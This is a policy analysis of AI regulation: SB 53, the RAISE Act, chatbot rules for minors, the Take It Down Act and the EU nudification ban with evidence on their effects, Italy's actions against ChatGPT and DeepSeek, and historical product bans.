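California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a report summarising their risk assessments. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects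 whistleblowers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model's first safety report about three weeks later, so early users had no report to consult. SB 53 sets a legal deadline for these reports, which were previously voluntary.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to have annual independent audits. No other state required such audits when the governor signed the law in July 2026.

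These laws are of limited use against the harms most people experience. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That definition excludes a chatbot that worsens the depression of thousands of users, one at a time, and an app that makes a million fake nudes.

Companies also choose what to promise in their safety frameworks. Some frameworks contain a "marginal-risk" clause that lets a developer consider releasing a riskier model if its competitors have already done so. Uuk reports that the EU's AI Office told developers in July 2026 that they could invoke such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and safeguards. In California, a company can still weaken its promises, but it must publish the new version of its framework and its reasons within 30 days of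 making a major change.

The EU also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The Commission's template asks large developers to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took. A newspaper can check whether its site is listed, but a small blog probably won't appear even if the developer copied it.

Without such rules, companies disclose less than they once did. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 for how much they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the two are hard to compare because the researchers changed some of the questions and added new companies. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data,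 computing power, how people used their models, and the effects of that use. The index measures openness, not safety, so a company with poor safety practices could score well by disclosing them fully.

### When disclosure leads to a change

Meehan (2023) argues in *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability* that disclosure laws appeal to politicians because they leave the public and the market to punish bad companies. The public often doesn't know what to look for, and companies can bury the important details in fine print. Meehan would therefore fund an agency to oversee independent audits and fine offenders. Hartzog and colleagues similarly call transparency a half measure.

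Disclosure can work when outsiders can check it. LAION, a German nonprofit, published a list of more than five billion links to captioned images, which developers used to train Stable Diffusion. Because the list was public, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory could search it for child sexual abuse material. In December 2023, he reported 3,226 suspected cases, of which other organisations had confirmed 1,008. LAION withdrew the dataset within days and released a cleaned version the following August, with 2,236 links removed, but this did not change the copies of Stable Diffusion that people had already downloaded. Outsiders could not run the same check on a company that kept its training data secret.

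A New York City law on hiring software had a much weaker result. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen applicants have had to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the results. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that play a large part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. A rejected applicant who finds no report can't tell whether the employer broke the law or didn't use a tool that the law covers.

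The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law and received almost none. The state comptroller's auditors reviewed 32 companies that the city had already checked and found at least 17 possible violations, while the city had found one.

SB 53 avoids one of these faults because it uses computing power and revenue to determine which companies it covers. But the incident reports are confidential, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, so outsiders can't check the reports as Thiel checked LAION's list. Only California's attorney general can seek the fines, so enforcement depends largely on whether the office has staff able to judge a technical report. In Illinois, trained auditors will read such reports, but if developers choose and pay their own auditors, as companies do for their accounts, the auditors will have a reason to be lenient.

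## Restricting particular uses and users

A use restriction bans a tool for particular purposes, users or settings, while its other uses stay lawful. Labels and safety reports, by contrast, leave people free to use the tool for anything the law already allows.

The facts an authority must establish depend on whether a law restricts a purpose, a group of users or a setting. Illinois's ban on AI therapy restricts a purpose, so someone must establish what a conversation was for, and a chatbot that comforts a grieving user can come close to providing therapy. An age limit restricts users, so companies must find out how old the person typing is. A classroom ban on chatbots restricts a setting, so a teacher can enforce it by looking around the room, but it stops applying when the pupil goes home.

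### Children, chatbots and classrooms

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, lets minors use companion chatbots but places duties on the operators. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit pictures. Because these duties apply only when the operator knows the user is a minor, it has a reason not to ask users their age. The GUARD Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in October 2025, would remove that incentive by requiring an age check for every user, and would bar minors from companion chatbots. Adults would then have to prove their age before confiding in a chatbot, and some would rather not hand over an identity document.

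There is little evidence that reminders or age restrictions protect children. Reminders may not achieve much, since Sewell Setzer became attached to a chatbot despite one. Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to under-18s while facing lawsuits, but that alone does not show that the teenagers were better off, because they may have moved to another chatbot.

The two largest US school districts restricted generative AI in September 2026. New York City banned student use in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). New York had previously blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, but lifted the block within about four months.

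The new bans are too recent for anyone to know how they affect learning. In November, Education Week described a Stanford review that found 1,686 papers on AI in schools, but only 52 could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. The Turkish experiment with a tutoring chatbot also found no significant gain on the exam, so young pupils may lose little if their school keeps chatbots out. But a ban that applies only at school doesn't cover homework, where pupils can most easily copy answers.

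### Who the deepfake laws bind

Sexual deepfakes are a better test of use restrictions, because hardly anyone defends them and researchers have measured what happened after lawmakers acted. Wired and Indicator have counted publicly reported incidents in 90 schools since 2023, involving more than 600 students (cited in Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026, *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*).

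The main American law is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The Act made it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without their consent, whether the image is real or AI-made. If an AI-made image shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Making a fake nude of an adult without showing it to anyone is not an offence under the Act.

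The Act also applies to platforms that mainly host their users' posts. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements. The Act places no duty on the company whose software made the image.

EFF opposed the removal rule because it lacks safeguards against false requests. A platform that has two days to decide and faces a penalty for a wrong decision has good reason to delete a picture even if it is lawful. Someone could exploit this to remove a news photograph or an adult performer's own work. The objection is fair, but it is weaker here than it would be against a defamation rule, because a moderator can usually see that a picture is sexual, while it may be impossible to establish quickly whether a statement is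 true.

The EU chose to act against the tools after an episode involving Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. In late December 2025, users discovered that Grok would undress women in photographs people had posted there. At the peak, it produced an estimated 6,700 such images an hour, according to Daffalla and colleagues. X first limited the feature to paying users, but this did not end the abuse. In mid-January, X announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

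The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not include a ban on nudification tools. Member states' governments added one to their negotiating position in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Spain had proposed the ban. In comments circulated by the Council of the EU (2026), Belgium supported protection that would apply before harm occurred, but did not want the ban to delay the rest of the package.

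The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) forbids providers to supply an AI system whose purpose is to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also forbids them to supply a system with a different purpose if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent this. Deployers break the law only if they use a system in order to make such images. A designer who uses a poorly protected image generator for advertisements does not break it, nor does someone who gets a nude picture by accident. The same rules apply to child sexual abuse material, for which consent is irrelevant.

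In the Swedish digital-rights blog post *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, Alexandersson (2026) interprets the ban as covering private individuals too. That is hard to reconcile with the AI Act's exception for personal activity, which leaves cases such as a teenager using AI at home to national criminal law. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to make it a crime to produce and publicly share sexual deepfakes, but they have until June 2027 to comply.

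| Party | Take It Down Act | EU law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maker of the tool | No duty | May not supply a nudification tool, or a general tool without adequate safeguards |
| Business that uses the tool to make a fake nude | Commits a crime if it publishes the picture | Breaks the ban by making the picture |
| Private person who makes a fake nude | Commits a crime if they publish the picture | Probably outside the ban, but national criminal law may apply |
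| Platform that hosts the picture | Must remove it within 48 hours of a valid request | Has duties under the Digital Services Act, with no fixed deadline |
| App store or search engine | No duty to exclude the tools | The largest must assess and reduce the risks of spreading them |
| Payment firm | No specific duty | No specific duty |

The new EU ban defines an intimate image narrowly, as one that realistically shows sexual activity or certain parts of the body, such as the genitals or exposed buttocks. The definition excludes cartoons and realistic pictures of partly undressed people whose intimate parts are covered. Many of the pictures that caused the outcry over Grok showed women in bikinis, and a provider could let users make most of those without breaking the ban. Lawmakers may have had a good reason, since a wider definition could have caught swimwear advertisements and apps for trying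 on clothes. But a girl whose classmates generate a picture of her in a bikini may feel as humiliated as if it showed her naked, and she would have to rely on other laws.

### What counts as an adequate safeguard

The ban is simplest to apply to a service that exists to undress people. Such a service would need a reliable way to collect and prove the depicted person's consent. According to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), the most popular sites rely on a checkbox that users tick to confirm they have the necessary consent. A ticked box doesn't prove that the woman in the photograph consented, and she may not know that the site exists.

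It is much harder to decide whether a general image generator is safe enough. The Act, as Jarovsky quotes it, requires measures that "reliably prevent" the forbidden images. The recitals, which explain a law and help judges interpret it, describe a slightly weaker standard. Under them, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. Examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output, and detecting users who abuse it. Neither text specifies how many failures are acceptable, so a company will probably emphasise the weaker wording while a victim's lawyer emphasises the stronger.

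Suppose a filter blocks 95% of forbidden requests, and each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. A user who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one picture (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the company suspends the account after three refusals, the chance falls to 14% (1 − 0.95³). The filter is equally accurate either way, so a regulator who tested only the filter would miss most of the difference. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from their failures, and a suspended user may open another account. A regulator therefore needs to test how the company handles persistent users as well as single requests.

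The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and will take comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Companies had to comply from 2 December, while the guidelines were still in draft.

For open-weight models, the dispute is about the developer's responsibility for modified versions as well as the quality of a filter. The AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not apply to prohibited systems. But a provider has to guard only against images that people can get without "significant technical modification". The European Union also says that corrective measures must be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and gives open-source releases as an example. A developer could argue that training an add-on for a downloaded model is a significant modification, and that the developer is therefore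 not responsible for the result.

The person who trained the add-on may not be responsible either. Alexandersson argues that the ban can cover someone who adapts a general model and supplies a finished AI system for making forbidden images, but does not clearly cover someone who distributes only the model's parameters. The 35,000 downloadable versions that Hawkins and colleagues found could fall into this gap, because many consist of a small add-on that a user must combine with other software. The provider of an add-on that only reproduces a person's face can argue that it has lawful uses, such as satire, but this defence is much weaker if the add-on was designed to undress people. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want the EU to apply the ban to the misuse of open-weight models and to "gateway" sites, which link to nudification tools but do not run them.

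### Ordinary apps without safeguards

The EU's rule for general tools could affect many products besides those that advertise undressing. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown universities found 420 apps in Apple's and Google's app stores that swap faces between pictures. People mostly use these apps for jokes, but if an app accepts any picture, they can also use it to put someone's face on a nude body.

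Daffalla and colleagues could test only 155 of the apps. Many others did not let users supply both pictures, worked only with video or did not run. The listings for another 43 had disappeared, but the researchers could not tell whether the stores had removed them. They tried four pairs of AI-made pictures on each app, covering men and women with light and dark skin, because filters can work better for some groups than others. They behaved like ordinary users and did not try to defeat any filters.

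About 70% of the apps had no technical safeguard against nude images (80% on Apple's store and 59% on Google's). None of the apps was described as a nudification tool, and most had no specific term forbidding such use. A store that looks for incriminating words in app descriptions would therefore have missed all of them, and would have to test what each app does, as the researchers did.

The audit shows that a basic safeguard is often missing, but it doesn't show how often people use these apps to make fake nudes, because it tested only what the apps permit. Some apps did block nude images, which suggests that developers can add the safeguard and keep the product, so this harm is separable in practice as well as in theory. In the EU, the makers of apps without it now risk a fine. In the United States, Daffalla and colleagues found few legal ways to restrict the software itself, which leaves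 the decision mostly to Apple and Google.

### The first days of the EU ban

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible from at least two EU countries on 2 December 2026. Mantzarlis worked with Benjamin Shultz, a researcher at the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, and they tested the ten sites with a realistic AI-made picture of a woman. Eight sites removed clothing, and six undressed her completely without asking for payment, according to Bot Mutiny.

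NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The only site that appeared to have closed was governed by Estonian law. One case proves little, but an operator has more to fear if an EU court can reach it.

Testing an undressing site with an AI-generated picture of a woman has a legal weakness, because the ban protects identifiable people. The site's lawyer could argue that undressing a woman who does not exist broke no rule. Researchers can hardly use a real woman's photograph without her consent, and if she consents, the resulting picture is lawful too. The test is still good evidence, because a site that requires only a ticked box cannot distinguish a real woman from an AI-generated one. It would be better if the authorities could demand the operator's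 records and inspect the safeguards directly.

Some authorities were not ready. Austria had not named one to enforce the ban, as the country's Green party complained on the first day (Grüne, 2026). Ireland's AI Office, which oversees many of the large technology companies, was five months old. The Green politician Lena Schilling compared an unenforced ban to a speed limit without speed cameras. Three days is too soon to conclude that the ban has failed, because a regulator normally has to identify an operator and hear its defence before punishing it. The evidence so far shows only that the threat of a fine was not enough to make most of the large sites close or block European users.

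The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but Jarovsky notes that small and medium-sized companies face the lower figure, as with the fine for unmarked content. In July 2025, Indicator estimated that 85 nudification sites together earned up to $36 million a year. If they shared the money equally, each would have a turnover of about $424,000 and face a maximum fine of about $30,000. A site that hid its owner and income might pay nothing. An order removing a site from the market would cost its owner more than the fine, if the authorities could enforce it.

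The ban gives victims another form of recourse. According to the European Commission, people can complain to the authorities or ask a court to enforce it. On the ban's first day, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudification apps. These companies have offices in Europe and will answer, unlike the anonymous owner of a website.

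### What happened after the American law passed

The best study of displacement covers the first months of the Take It Down Act. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025, and the president had already indicated he would sign it. A week later, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed permanently, saying that a "critical service provider" had withdrawn its service. Nobody has confirmed that the bill was the reason.

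Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined whether people then posted less or went elsewhere. They counted weekly activity from November 2024 to September 2025 on three other forums that host sexual material. One was an anonymous message board where people ask others for images. They called the other two Website A and Website B to avoid sending visitors there.

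A simple comparison of activity before and after the vote could mislead, because a forum may grow for reasons unrelated to the law. The researchers therefore used a method called synthetic control:

1. They took sections of each forum devoted to other kinds of pornography, which the law should not have affected much.
2. They gave each of these sections a weight, so that the weighted mixture followed the deepfake section's activity as closely as possible before 28 April.
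3. They used the same mixture after 28 April as an estimate of what the deepfake section would have looked like without the vote and the closure.
4. They measured the gap between that estimate and the real activity.

To check whether a gap was due to chance, the researchers repeated the analysis for each of the other sections, as if the law had affected that section instead. A result is convincing if the deepfake section departs from its estimate more sharply than any of the others do from theirs. With 27 sections in the comparison, the chance of coming first by luck is 1 in 27, or 0.037.

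| Forum and activity | Average weekly gap after 28 April | Chance of a result this extreme by luck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Message board: posts in the requests section | +3,294 | 0.100 |
| Website A: deepfake posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A: newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B: posts tagged as AI-generated | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B: newly active contributors of such posts | +11 | 0.018 |
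| Website B: posts tagged as fakes | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B: posts tagged as celebrities | −65 | 0.167 |

Five of the seven measures rose clearly above the estimate, while the other two changed no more than chance could explain. The result for the message board is less certain than its size suggests, because with only ten sections available for comparison, the lowest possible p-value was 0.100. The gaps between the measures and the estimate were large, at about half of Website A's average weekly deepfake posts over the period, a third of the message board's requests and a ninth of Website B's AI posts.

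Most of the people affected were not famous. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the text of 1,000 opening posts from the message board's requests section and found that 86% asked for a sexual fake of someone. The posts often described the target as a girlfriend, wife, colleague or classmate.

The increase is too large to come only from people who moved from MrDeepfakes. Earlier researchers had counted 48,734 posts there over its seven years, or roughly 130 a week, and Website A alone gained more than five times as many. MrDeepfakes may have been busier near the end, but the difference suggests that overall activity was growing.

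Image generators improved and spread during 2025, which also weakens the claim that the law and the closure caused the increase. This growth would have increased posts in an AI section but not in the comparison sections, and the method would count that difference as an effect of the intervention. On Website A, activity began to rise in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. Users may have anticipated the law, or reacted to Britain's Online Safety Act, which set a deadline for websites that month. When the researchers moved the starting date back to 16 March, the gap remained about the same, but they could not separate the effects of the two laws. The message board had also been offline from 14 to 25 April, so its figures just before the vote are unusual.

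The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the new criminal law and the closure of MrDeepfakes quickly reduced the posting of sexual deepfakes. It is weaker evidence that they increased posting, and it doesn't cover viewing. MrDeepfakes was a well-known public archive whose videos had drawn more than 1.5 billion views. If some casual viewers never found a replacement, the harm to the women in those videos may have fallen even while people posted more elsewhere.

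The data also end on 30 September 2025, almost eight months before platforms had to comply with the 48-hour rule, so they don't measure how well that rule works. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that the three forums were taking the images down during the study, when the law did not yet require it.

### Whether platforms remove the pictures

The 48-hour rule will probably affect the forums differently. Website B names a contact person and generally responds to removal requests, so a legal deadline could make it respond faster. Website A offers no way to request removal and appears to use infrastructure connected with Belize. Posts on the message board disappear within days anyway, often before anyone could process a request, but other users may have saved the pictures by then.

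An experiment on X suggests that a legal duty can greatly affect what a large platform removes. Qiwei and colleagues (2024) posted 50 AI-made nude images from accounts they controlled, then reported half as copyright violations and half under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others in the three weeks that the researchers waited.

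American copyright law explains the contrast. A platform that ignores a valid copyright notice can lose its protection from lawsuits over what its users post. X had no comparable reason to act on the other reports at the time of the audit, but the Take It Down Act gives it one. The audit was small and covered a single platform, and the women in the pictures were not real, so it does not show how X treats a complaint from an actual victim today. Repeating it now would directly test the 48-hour rule.

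Any removal rule requires the victim to find the picture first. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members who were depicted in sexual deepfakes or associated with them. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. The figure includes weak associations, such as an old search result whose content is gone. The researchers found live manipulated images of eight members, all women, while another 22 appeared on gateway sites that put a link to a nudification app beside their biography or portrait. A gateway page may contain no sexual image, so a rule about removing images would leave it online even though it links to a tool for making them.

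Unlike politicians, most schoolgirls don't have staff who can search for such pages. They may learn of a picture only after their classmates have passed it around in private messages, which the 48-hour rule mostly does not cover.

### Where pressure works

The makers of the tools respond to pressure when they have a business to protect. X restricted Grok within weeks of the outcry, although no nudification ban was in force. Pressure can also reach less reputable companies. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification sites, which had received more than 200 million visits in six months. He relied partly on California's Unfair Competition Law, the general statute that the four nonprofits later used against the AI laboratories. Eleven sites have since shut down or become unavailable in California, and one company agreed to pay $100,000.

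Other sites kept the trade going. Indicator's July 2025 analysis found that the 85 sites it followed had an average of 18.5 million visitors a month. The ten largest alone received 38 million visits in October 2026. These figures don't show that traffic doubled, because one visitor can make several visits, but there is no sign in them that the trade has shrunk. Suing operators one by one is worthwhile for the victims of those sites, but it is too slow to contain the rest.

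Companies that provide hosting and other technical services can close a site overnight, as one apparently did to MrDeepfakes. There are few such companies, and Indicator found that Amazon or Cloudflare served 62 of the 85 sites. But a determined operator can find another supplier, as Website A seems to do by using several companies and addresses. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum. Even when the authorities seize a site's domain name, its pages can remain in search results. Shultz and colleagues found leftover results for 26 members of the European Parliament, some from seized domains, and recommend that search engines remove all results for a domain once it is seized.

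Payment firms can affect what a site allows as well as whether it survives. In May 2025, Civitai lost its card processor and banned models that depict real people. Hawkins and colleagues had earlier counted nearly 35,000 versions of such models, many of them hosted on Civitai. 404 Media reported in July that users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to another website. That is serious displacement, but the gap between the two figures suggests that many models did not move, at least at first. Civitai also turned to cryptocurrency, so losing its card processor did not force it to close. Payment firms also have no direct control over free use. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes a service that gives the first few pictures free to anyone with an email address. Such a service still needs paying customers to cover the cost of its free pictures,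 so payment firms can put pressure on it indirectly.

App stores are the most promising point of control for apps on phones. Apple and Google decide which apps they carry, and the European Commission says that people often find nudification apps through their stores. Both companies have removed such apps after press coverage, though Daffalla and colleagues note that some remained. The face-swap audit shows that the stores have not tested ordinary apps for missing safeguards. A store could run the same four-picture test before it accepts an app. App makers would have a strong reason to pass, because they would otherwise lose most of their customers. The test would not affect websites, which do not need a store's permission.

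The people who make and share the pictures seem to respond least. On the forums that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied, the threat of federal prison did not visibly reduce posting. Anonymous users may not have expected to be caught, and a teenager who acts on impulse may not know the law. Prosecution can still bring some justice to a victim who knows who did it, as in a school. Removing the easy-to-use tools may deter the impulsive teenager better than a longer sentence would.

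Current law thus puts the fewest specific duties on some of the companies that respond most readily. Shultz and colleagues would require app stores, payment firms, hosting companies and domain registrars to check whom they serve. They also propose liability for "failure to prevent", on a British model. Under Britain's bribery law, a company is liable when someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent that. Under a similar rule, a payment firm would have to show that it had looked for nudification sites among its customers and dropped them.

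Such a duty could harm lawful businesses. A payment firm earns little from any one small site and could face a large penalty for keeping the wrong one, so it may drop every site with sexual content. In July 2025, the games marketplace Itch.io hid thousands of adult games from its search results after payment firms raised concerns, although many of the games were legal. A legislature could limit this harm by requiring firms to cut off only the services that a regulator or court has identified, and by letting those services appeal. This narrower rule would be slower, and some operators would reopen under a new name before they were identified again. A regulator could act within days against sites that openly advertise undressing people, because the advertisements are the evidence.

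## What broad bans have achieved

Supporters of harm mitigation often say that bans fail, while supporters of prohibition answer that governments rarely try them. There is little evidence from bans on generative AI. ChatGPT is unavailable in some countries, including China, Russia and Iran, but these countries can still have other chatbots, as China has DeepSeek. The best-documented case is Italy, which went without ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. Older bans on chemicals, fuel and alcohol offer much more evidence, though about very different products.

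### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted urgently, before finishing its investigation, using its general power to limit data processing under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*). It accused OpenAI of failing to tell people how it used their data, collecting personal data to train its models without a proper legal basis, and giving out inaccurate information about people. It also objected that nothing kept out children under 13, even though OpenAI's own terms excluded them.

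OpenAI itself then blocked Italian users, since it could not realistically run a chatbot without processing what they typed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

Less than two weeks later, the authority set its conditions for ChatGPT's return. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine measures, seven of which OpenAI had to complete by 30 April:

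- publish a notice explaining how it trained its models on personal data, addressed to non-users as well as users;
- let people in Italy object to its use of data about them that it had obtained from third parties;
- let them correct false statements about themselves, or have their data erased if correction was technically impossible;
- show users the privacy notice before they registered;
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
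- let users object to such training if it chose legitimate interest;
- ask users their age and turn away those who said they were under 18.

OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April. Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023) describes the new information page, which covered people whose data appeared in public sources even if they had never used ChatGPT. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* adds that OpenAI gave all European users a form to keep their chats out of training, so the order helped people outside Italy too. The authority still required OpenAI to introduce a real age-verification system and run a public information campaign.

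These changes were modest compared with the original accusation. OpenAI could keep training on scraped personal data without asking permission, as long as people could object. The age check relied on whatever age a child typed in. Someone who shares Amnesty International's view of scraping would say that the authority identified the right problem but accepted a weak remedy.

Italy's order against ChatGPT covered one company, left other AI tools alone and ended when the company met stated conditions. It was therefore a strict form of regulation, although Italian users experienced it as a ban. The regulator issued it under a general privacy law that predated ChatGPT, which supports the case for relying on existing law.

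The suspension worked much faster than the fine that followed. In November 2024, the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to run the information campaign. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it a year later. The court did not rule on the accusations, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). OpenAI had acquired a recognised base in Ireland during the investigation, so the case belonged to the Irish authority.

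### What Italian programmers did during the block

Italy's block on ChatGPT gave economists a natural experiment because neighbouring countries kept access. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied 8,193 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italian users' activity with the change among users in Austria and France over the same days, a method called difference-in-differences. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the likelihood of releasing a new version of a program fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Other measures of their work showed no clear change, nor did any measure for users who listed no organisation.

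In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) found that Italy's block had no clear overall effect on programmers' output. This paper replaces their earlier one, which found that the ban halved output. They used data on more than 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison, and examined four working days before the block and four after. On an average day, about 23% of users did some productive work on the site. The block raised that share by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of 0.9 points to a rise of 2.1. Italians did close fewer "issues", which are reported bugs and other tasks.

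Less experienced users (those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later) did slightly better without ChatGPT, though the effect shrank within days. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and projects accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to code whose faults they could not recognise, but admit that ChatGPT may instead have been a distraction.

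*Beyond Code* (2025) examined the same block and estimated that Italian developers' productivity fell 8.7% immediately afterwards. These estimates are too far apart to show how losing a chatbot affects programmers. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout. Current models also write far better code than the ChatGPT of early 2023, so a ban today would probably harm programmers' productivity much more.

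Many Italians looked for a way round the block. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user in Milan appear to be in Paris. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that, on a scale from 0 to 100, Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on the first working day and by an average of 21 points over the week. The number of people using bridges, harder-to-block entry points to the anonymity network Tor, rose by roughly 9%, while ordinary Tor use barely changed. *Beyond Code* reports that VPN searches returned to normal once ChatGPT came back.

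These figures show that the block was easy to evade and that people quickly tried, but they don't measure what share of use continued despite it (the *s* in the earlier model). They cover everyone online in Italy, not only ChatGPT users, and people who searched for a VPN may not have used one. Evasion also makes the productivity results harder to interpret, because a programmer who got around the block on the first morning was barely affected by it.

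### DeepSeek stays online

Italy's action against DeepSeek was worded more severely but achieved less. On 28 January 2025, the Garante asked the Chinese company how it handled Italians' data. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had never entered the Italian market, that European privacy law did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from Italian stores. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) rejected this position and imposed an immediate, "definitive" limit on processing the data of people in Italy. It noted that the app was gone but the website still worked for people with existing accounts.

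DeepSeek's website was still working ten months later. On 10 December 2025, officials from Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, recorded its reply to the question "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?"). They were investigating whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false. On 16 December, the authority accepted promises from the company, including a permanent warning in Italian, terms of use in Italian for visitors with Italian internet addresses, and work to reduce false answers (AGCM, 2025). AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026) confirms that the authority closed the case without finding an infringement.

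One Italian authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and another then negotiated what it should tell its Italian users. DeepSeek had no office outside China, so the privacy authority had little leverage over it. The company cooperated when the request was easy to meet. According to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026), DeepSeek must report that it has carried out its promises, but need not prove that false answers have become less common. Even blocking the website completely would have left DeepSeek's open-weight models on the computers of people who had downloaded them.

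### Chemicals, petrol and alcohol

Three older bans differ in almost every respect that might matter for AI.

| | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Leaded petrol | Alcohol in the United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | Treaty in 1987; production of CFCs, the main group, due to end by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 elsewhere | American limits from the 1970s and ban for road vehicles in 1996; last country stopped in 2021 | 1920 to 1933 |
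| Measured effect | Countries have phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances | Average blood lead in the U.S. fell 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990 | Consumption fell to about 30% of its earlier level, then recovered to 60–70% |
| Substitute | Yes, though companies developed much of it after controls were in prospect | Yes, unleaded petrol | None that had the same effect on the drinker |
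| Producers | A small number of chemical companies, five of them American | A handful of makers of the lead additive, and eventually one for cars | About 1,300 breweries, many distilleries and wineries, and later countless households |
| Secret production | Possible in a small factory, but detectable in the air | Difficult, because the additive is highly poisonous and requires a chemical plant | Easy, with sugar, yeast and a still |

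**Ozone.** Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, destroyed the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them in most aerosols in 1978. The Montreal Protocol began as regulation, requiring countries only to halve CFC production by the late 1990s. As the evidence and the substitutes improved, governments moved to a full phase-out, except for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. A 2022 UN scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer over most of the world would return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

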